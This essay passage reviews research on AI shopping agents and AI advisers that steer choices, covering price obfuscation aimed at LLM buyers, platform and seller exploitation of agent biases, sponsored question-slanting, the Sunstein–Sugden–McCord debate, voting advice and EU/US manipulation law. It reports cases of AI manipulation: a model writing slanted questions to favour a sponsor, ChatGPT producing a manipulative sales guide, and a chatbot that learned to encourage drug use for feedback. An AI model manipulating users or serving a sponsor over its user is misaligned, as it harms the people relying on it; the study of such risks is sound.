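Sellers can also respond to AI buyers by making their prices harder to work out. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) studies two sellers of a subscription. Each can add 0, 4 or 8 invented units to its monthly price. Each can also describe the price plainly, with the clauses in a different order, or in terms that need converting, such as annual amounts. The description never changes what the buyer owes.

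The buyer, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, gets one of two kinds of help. With a calculator, it writes a formula for each seller's total price, and a program does the arithmetic and picks the better offer. With verified totals, it receives the correct total for each offer and makes the choice itself. Consumer surplus is what the chosen service is worth to the buyer, minus its total price and a small allowance for computing.

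| | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option, every mix of offers equally common | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Consumer surplus with those offers | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Consumer surplus once sellers choose their offers | 32.9 | 53.1 |

For the last row, Ning calculated which offers the sellers would settle on if neither could expect to gain by changing its own. Both sellers add 4 to the price against the calculator and nothing against verified totals.

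A buyer with a calculator makes fewer mistakes than one with verified totals, but its mistakes are profitable for sellers. In one case the model left some charges out of its formulas and calculated the two totals as 129 and 162 instead of 166.8 and 288, so it chose an offer worth 60 to the buyer over one worth 121.2. If a seller's rival adds 4 to its price and reorders the clauses, the seller earns an average of 28.2 by doing the same, 17.7 by stating the same price plainly, and 20.4 by reordering the clauses without adding the 4. But a seller facing a buyer with verified totals earns more by cutting its price.

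Ning proves that sellers would have no reason to complicate prices if the buyer always calculated them correctly. Letting an imperfect buyer reason for longer is not a reliable substitute for correct calculation. In a test on 12 of the 48 scenarios, letting the model reason at length without a calculator raised its accuracy to 87%, but the sellers' best responses could still leave consumers with a surplus as low as −4.3. With the calculator, the lowest surplus on the same scenarios was 18.1.

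The advantage of verified totals is uncertain. It ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning recalculated it on resampled sets of scenarios, so another set of contracts could reverse the ranking. Ning also invented the contracts, the costs and the value of each service, and supplied the correct totals for free, whereas a real comparison service would have to pay someone to check them. The study is still a good reason not to judge a shopping agent only by how often it picks the best offer from a fixed list, because sellers will write their next offers with the agent in mind.

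### The same bias in every copy

Human shoppers have different weaknesses, so a sales trick that works on one person often fails on the next. Suppose a trick costs $300 to develop and earns $1 from each shopper it works on. If it works on one in ten of a seller's 1,000 customers, it earns $100 and is not worth developing. If all 1,000 use the same shopping agent and the trick works on that agent, it earns $1,000. A consistent bias is also easier to discover by trial and error, but the developer can fix it for all 1,000 customers with one update.

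*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that discover such biases separately. The platform decides how to rank products, which ones get a badge and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers decide how far to tailor their descriptions to the agent and how much to pay for prominence. The two sides don't communicate, and each repeats whatever earned it more money. The agent is a formula that favours products near the top of the list and those with badges or tailored descriptions. The table gives averages over 100 runs, compared with a market that ranks products by quality and has no manipulation.

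| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the separate effects simply added up, consumers would lose 17.4% when both sides learn. They lose more than twice that because the platform's ranking determines which sellers benefit from their tactics. Sellers of better products earn more per sale, so they can invest more in their descriptions. When the platform ranks by quality, this draws the agent toward better products. Once the platform sells the top positions, sellers of poor products can buy them, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. Antitrust enforcement relies on finding an agreement between companies, and the companies in this market have not made one.

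When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the extra harm from both sides learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. But the agent would still shop badly without them, because its formula gives so little weight to quality and price. Under the published settings, it would choose almost at random, picking the best product 17% of the time and the worst 16%. Consumers would then get a surplus of about 0.14 per purchase, compared with 0.30 in the fair market and 0.19 in the exploited one when the agent has its biases. The biased agent did well in the fair market mainly because it followed an honest ranking and badge.

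The simulation also assumes a strong preference for products near the top of the list. Affonso based this on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Other tests have found weaker effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the order of the hotels had almost no effect on most models' choices, although one model gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 percentage points. The agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first option in 56.3% of trials, compared with 50% for an even split. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position affected most models less than it affected human participants.

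These differences between models limit how many shoppers a single trick can affect, because a trick that works on one agent may fail on another. The danger is greatest if most shoppers use the same model. It would also help if people checked the agent's choices, but only partly. When Affonso's simulated consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations, they still lost 15.1%.

### Steering with a question

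An assistant that shows its user several products can steer the choice even if it ranks them correctly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that the product displayed beside the best one can make a shopper switch to a worse product. Letting the agent choose removes this problem, but the agent still has to find out what its user wants, and can do so in a biased way.

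*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tests this with two products and a simulated user who honestly answers one question. A separate recommender then picks a product without knowing which one has a sponsor. In one example, headphones A cost 103 and headphones B cost 114. B is more comfortable, A is better on another feature, and their battery lives are equal. If B's maker is the sponsor, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about comfort will answer "comfort", but so will a user who cares most about the feature where A is better. The recommender picks B for both, even though A suits the second user better.

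Li compared three instructions to the model that wrote the questions, using 40 cases. When Li told the model to ask about a useful difference between the products, the recommender chose the sponsored one 40% of the time. The rate was also 40% when Li told the model that the platform would benefit from a sale but asked it to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. Compared with the neutral question, the last instruction left the user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

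The experiment is small, and Li invented the products' scores and the users' preferences. The result for the mild instruction also gives no sign that a commercial motive alone would produce slanted questions. But the experiment does show that an auditor would have to check the questions as well as the recommendations. An AI judge examined 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, even in the five where the user lost noticeably. A separate check on whether the question covered the main difference between the products flagged all 20. Asking a further, neutral question whenever the first left too much doubt about the user's preferences removed nearly all of the loss.

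## The case for and against AI that steers people toward better choices

An AI assistant can use its knowledge of people against them, by wording its questions to suit a sponsor, or use it to save them from mistakes they would regret. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, argues that the law should allow tools that help people avoid such mistakes, and might even require them. These tools, which he calls choice engines, ask a person about her situation and recommend what to choose. A choice engine might rank three cars as good, better and best for her, or ask "are you sure?" before she picks a pension fund with high fees.

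### Why steer people at all?

The case for steering starts from the claim that people make predictable mistakes. In a 2024 draft of the article, Sunstein cites research by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. Such a buyer would turn down a car that costs $2,000 more but saves $5,000 in fuel, because she would value the savings at $1,950 at most, and end up $3,000 worse off. Other studies he cites found that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, so the size of this mistake is disputed.

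Some steering is also unavoidable. An employer has to either enrol new staff in the pension plan or leave them out until they ask. Many will stay with the default they are given, which is a reason to choose the one that helps them.

A single default can't help everyone, though, and Sunstein thinks AI has most to offer here. He notes that calorie labels seem to work better on people who already have self-control than on those who lack it. Automatic enrolment can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 workers join the pension plan unprompted. Another 10 haven't got round to joining and would gain $400 a year each if they did. The last 30 would lose $200 a year each by joining, because they should pay off expensive credit-card debts first. If the firm enrols everyone and nobody opts out, participation rises from 60% to 100%, but the workers are $2,000 a year worse off in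 total.

A choice engine that knew about the debts would enrol only the 10 and gain them $4,000. If it misjudged a share e of the 40 undecided workers, the total gain would be

4,000 × (1 − e) − 6,000 × e = 4,000 − 10,000 × e

so it would still do some good as long as it was wrong about fewer than 40% of them.

Thaler and Sunstein's test for such interventions in *Nudge* is whether they make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen. A man with heart disease who forgets his pills is glad when his doctor texts him a reminder. A smoker trying to quit may be glad of the gruesome picture on the packet.

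Sunstein admits that the test sometimes doesn't settle which default to choose. He imagines Mary, whose default health insurance is a cheap plan with thin coverage. She likes it and keeps it. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan that covers more, and she likes that one too. Both defaults pass the test because each makes her better off as judged by herself.

### Does the adviser know what people want?

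The economist Robert Sugden, in a 2018 reply to Sunstein, argues that cases like Mary's undermine the test. Defenders of nudges often assume that people have stable preferences beneath their biases, which an adviser could uncover by imagining them fully informed and free of error. Sugden thinks there is no support in psychology for the idea that such preferences exist. He discusses Thomas, a patient in Sunstein's article who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. If, shortly before surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused, because his approval depends on which description he saw last.

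Sunstein answers that the test still rules out anything people would dislike once they had it, and that in the remaining cases we have to look directly at their welfare. That is reasonable, but it means somebody other than Thomas decides what counts as his welfare. A chatbot could do better than the doctor's single framing by describing the operation both ways and asking Thomas which considerations matter more to him. His decision would then no longer depend on which framing he happened to hear, though this may not reveal a hidden preference.

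Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. About 70% of the roughly 200 people in Sunstein's online survey agreed that they had a self-control problem. Sugden objects that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that let customers of a British betting firm lock their own accounts. Of the firm's 2.7 million users, about 3,000 a week locked their accounts, or just under 6% over a year if nobody used the button twice. Neither figure settles how many people want help, since a gambler may want to stop and still not press the button.

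An older form of the objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can't know the "particular circumstances of time and place" that individuals know. Debating this with Sunstein at the Cato Institute, the economist Mario Rizzo cited a study in which 29% of people were too impatient about money and 33% were too patient. A nudge toward saving would push the second group the wrong way. Biases can also offset each other. Someone who undervalues the future but overestimates what she will need in retirement may be saving about the right amount, and correcting only one mistake would make her worse off.

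Choice engines can address part of this, because they can treat patient and impatient people differently. But more data about what people do won't always show which of their actions are mistakes. Rizzo gives the example of a dieter who eats junk food at weekends. She may be breaking her diet, or the weekend junk food may make it bearable. Her shopping records look the same either way, so an engine would have to ask her which is true, and she may not know.

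Sunstein replies that we should compare the errors an intervention causes with the errors it prevents, instead of demanding a perfect adviser. Hayek's argument is also weaker against an engine that a person picks from many rivals than against a government plan. It becomes stronger again if the law requires people to use a single engine, or if most people end up using the same one.

### Losing the habit of choosing

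Brendan McCord argues in *Brave New Nudge* (Cosmos Institute) that even a choice engine that was always right might do harm. He is responding to *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026), which argues that choice engines are compatible with the liberalism of Hayek and John Stuart Mill. Sunstein reads Mill as defending free choice mainly because people know their own situation best, but McCord points out that Mill also compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years keeps her right to refuse them but may lose the ability to tell when she should. As her judgement weakens, the engine's advantage over her grows, which gives her more reason to defer to it.

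McCord's main evidence is an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. It shows that people can do better work while learning less. But a second version of the tool, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the loss. The students were also trying to learn mathematics, whereas most people buying a fridge aren't trying to learn anything, and they could spend the time they save on decisions they care about more. McCord worries about people handing over every important choice for years, which no experiment has tested.

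In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies to a similar complaint by noting that many nudges, such as warnings and calorie labels, are educational. That defence fits an engine that explains its ranking, but not one that shows only a product marked "Best for you", a design he also considers.

### Biased advisers and dishonest ones

Language models can share human biases, as Sunstein acknowledges, and may have others that nobody has named. The people who build or commission them may also want something other than the user's welfare. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, quote Sunstein's concession that planners might claim to find a bias "when there is no such thing". A pension provider, for example, has an obvious motive to build an engine that treats reluctance to pay the provider's fees as a bias.

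Sunstein also showed that the helpful tool differs little from the harmful one. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it wrote one with ten tactics, including anchoring, false scarcity and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. An AI tool would need the same knowledge of these tactics to help a buyer resist them.

This is a weak reason not to build helpful engines, since sellers can build harmful ones regardless, but a better reason to worry about trust. McCord argues that people who have learned to defer to a good adviser will be easy for a bad one to exploit, including the same adviser after its owner changes the instructions. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, agree that the personalisation behind good advice can also be used to exploit people, and that unsophisticated consumers are most at risk.

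Sunstein proposes regulation, including limits on hidden fees and on options that are worse than another in every respect. Suppose two funds track the same index, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1%. Someone with $100,000 pays about $900 a year more in the more expensive fund and gets nothing for it, so a regulator could bar an engine from recommending that fund. Such a rule would not help when both options are reasonable and the engine favours its sponsor's, as in most of the shopping experiments.

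### Why the case is weaker for votes

A choice engine for cars can take the buyer's aims as given, because she is the one who will drive the car and pay for the fuel. Voters, however, disagree about aims. If one wants lower taxes and another wants better hospitals, neither is making an error that an engine could correct. Most of the effects of a vote also fall on other people, so a voter's happiness with her choice doesn't show that it was a good one. And while a car buyer finds out if her car breaks down, a voter gets little feedback, because she never sees how the city would have fared under the other candidate.

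Mistaken voting advice can also change an election result if the mistakes all favor the same candidate. Suppose 10,000 people get advice about two candidates, and it leads one in ten to vote for the candidate they would have rejected on reflection. If the mistakes fall evenly on both sides, about 500 votes move each way and the margin barely changes. If everyone uses one chatbot that always errs in the same direction, one candidate gains 1,000 votes and the other loses 1,000, so the margin shifts by 2,000. The employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions would then have moved 1,000 votes besides casting her own, which is hard to reconcile with political equality even if she meant well.

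Newspaper owners have long had unequal influence too, and democracies tolerate it. But everyone can read the same editorial, and rivals can answer it. A chatbot advises each voter privately and in different words, so an opponent may never learn which claims to rebut.

A chatbot could still help a voter find a polling place or explain what each candidate has promised on the issues she cares about. Like the GPS, it would then be helping her reach a goal she had chosen. But the questions it asks about her priorities could favour one side, just as they could favour one of the two pairs of headphones.

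### Five tests

The objections suggest five tests for acceptable steering. The adviser should pursue the user's own aim, which answers the worry that it doesn't know or care what she wants. It should disclose that aim and any sponsor. It should influence her through true reasons, fairly chosen. She should be willing to endorse the influence once she knows how it worked, and she should be able to refuse it easily. The table applies these tests to four cases.

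| Test | Debunking chatbot | Sponsored recommendation | Savings default | Chatbot that recommends a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim is the user's own | Yes, if she wants to know what is true | Only by coincidence | Yes, for people who mean to save | Only if it works from her stated priorities |
| The aim is disclosed | Easy to do | Only with a clear label | Yes, if the employer explains it | A hidden lean may escape even its maker |
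| It works through true reasons | Yes, if the claims are accurate and fair | Partly, since it plays down rivals | No, it works through inertia | Depends on which facts it selects |
| The user would endorse it once told | Probably | Many would, but some would not | Most savers would, but not people with costly debts | Hard to know |
| Refusing is easy | Yes, she can end the chat | She can refuse the product but not the pitch | Yes, though few people bother | Yes |

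The debunking chatbot does best, provided that its operator lets it follow the evidence instead of settling the conclusion in advance.

The savings default is the awkward case, because people widely accept it even though it fails the third test. Employees stay in the plan because leaving takes effort, not because anyone has given them a reason to save. We could treat this as a small wrong that the benefits outweigh. But silent defaults have been excused partly because explaining a pension to every employee costs too much, and a chatbot could do that for very little and then ask each employee to decide. The default would still be useful for people who never reply, but it would be harder to justify as a substitute for asking.

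Endorsement is an unreliable test on its own, because Mary endorses whichever plan she has. It is better evidence if people approve both before and after the influence, or if they have seen the alternative presented just as favourably. In the eBook experiment, readers learned which books were sponsored and could then change their minds, which is close to such a check for sponsored products.

An outsider can check fairly easily whether a system discloses its aim and lets people refuse. It is harder to check whether the aim is really the user's and whether the facts are fairly chosen, as hard as checking whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its advertisers. A company could therefore meet the first two conditions and fail the others, for example with a shopping assistant that is labelled but gives slanted information.

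Passing all five tests would also not settle the case of the candidate, because the tests apply to one adviser and one user, while the worry about political equality arises from millions of voters having the same adviser.

### What the law forbids

Legislators have drawn their lines in different places. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Must the harm be significant? | Does it cover votes? |
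|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Applies | Yes | In principle |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Applies | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Applies | Not for deception | No |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Applies | No | Yes, for political adverts |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | No | No |

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and the same harm requirement applies.

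An earlier draft of the EU's AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI site, objected that there is little evidence these work. It also asked lawmakers to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques but did not add either of those harms.

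In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity, scale and duration all matter. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it can cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate users to get positive feedback from them, like the simulated therapist that encouraged drug use. Transparent persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains legal.

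The harm condition permits a lot of manipulation. A shopper who pays $4 too much for a water bottle has not suffered significant harm, nor has someone whose AI companion pleads with her to stay another minute. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. They also give a practical reason to assess the process rather than the harm. Before a company releases a model, testers can observe whether it uses manipulative techniques, but not how it will affect its users.

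Consumer law has a lower threshold. The EU directive prohibits a misleading practice if it is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision she otherwise wouldn't. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A chatbot that hides a sponsor's payment would probably break both rules, but it might break neither if it disclosed the payment and then described every rival book in a single dull sentence.

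### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the EU directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader from designing an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data-protection law cover. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU. Article 10 seems to cover the companion apps' guilt-tripping farewells, without requiring proof of significant harm.

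The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include anyone whose misfortune or circumstances are serious enough to impair their judgement. That might protect someone newly bereaved, whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act could miss, but probably not someone who is just tired and shopping at midnight. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising protects only minors and sensitive data such as health records.

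In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers AI agents that act for people, and that the Commission expects it to prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including lost time. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and thinks the act still leaves too much for users to do. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) regard it as an open question whether people who use AI agents would be well protected. The technology trade group CCIA instead objects that the act duplicates existing law, as Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they enter into force.

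### Political advertising and company rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires political adverts to carry a label and identify who paid for them. It also restricts the use of personal data to target them online, and bans targeting based on profiles built from sensitive data such as political opinions. A campaign that paid for a chatbot to promote its candidate would probably have to comply. A chatbot that leans toward a candidate because of its training data, with no sponsor, probably isn't advertising. The AI Act lists systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which means they face duties such as risk management instead of a ban. An accidental lean, however, is not an intended use.

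The case for steering people is weakest for votes, but US law does less to stop a chatbot's maker from steering voters than from steering shoppers. This is because the Federal Trade Commission polices commerce, and the First Amendment gives political speech strong protection.

That leaves a lot to the companies' own rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and it can change those rules. Under the 2025 version, the models were not to pursue their own agenda by manipulating users, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively, which comes close to the first three tests. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, so more now depends on the model's judgement.
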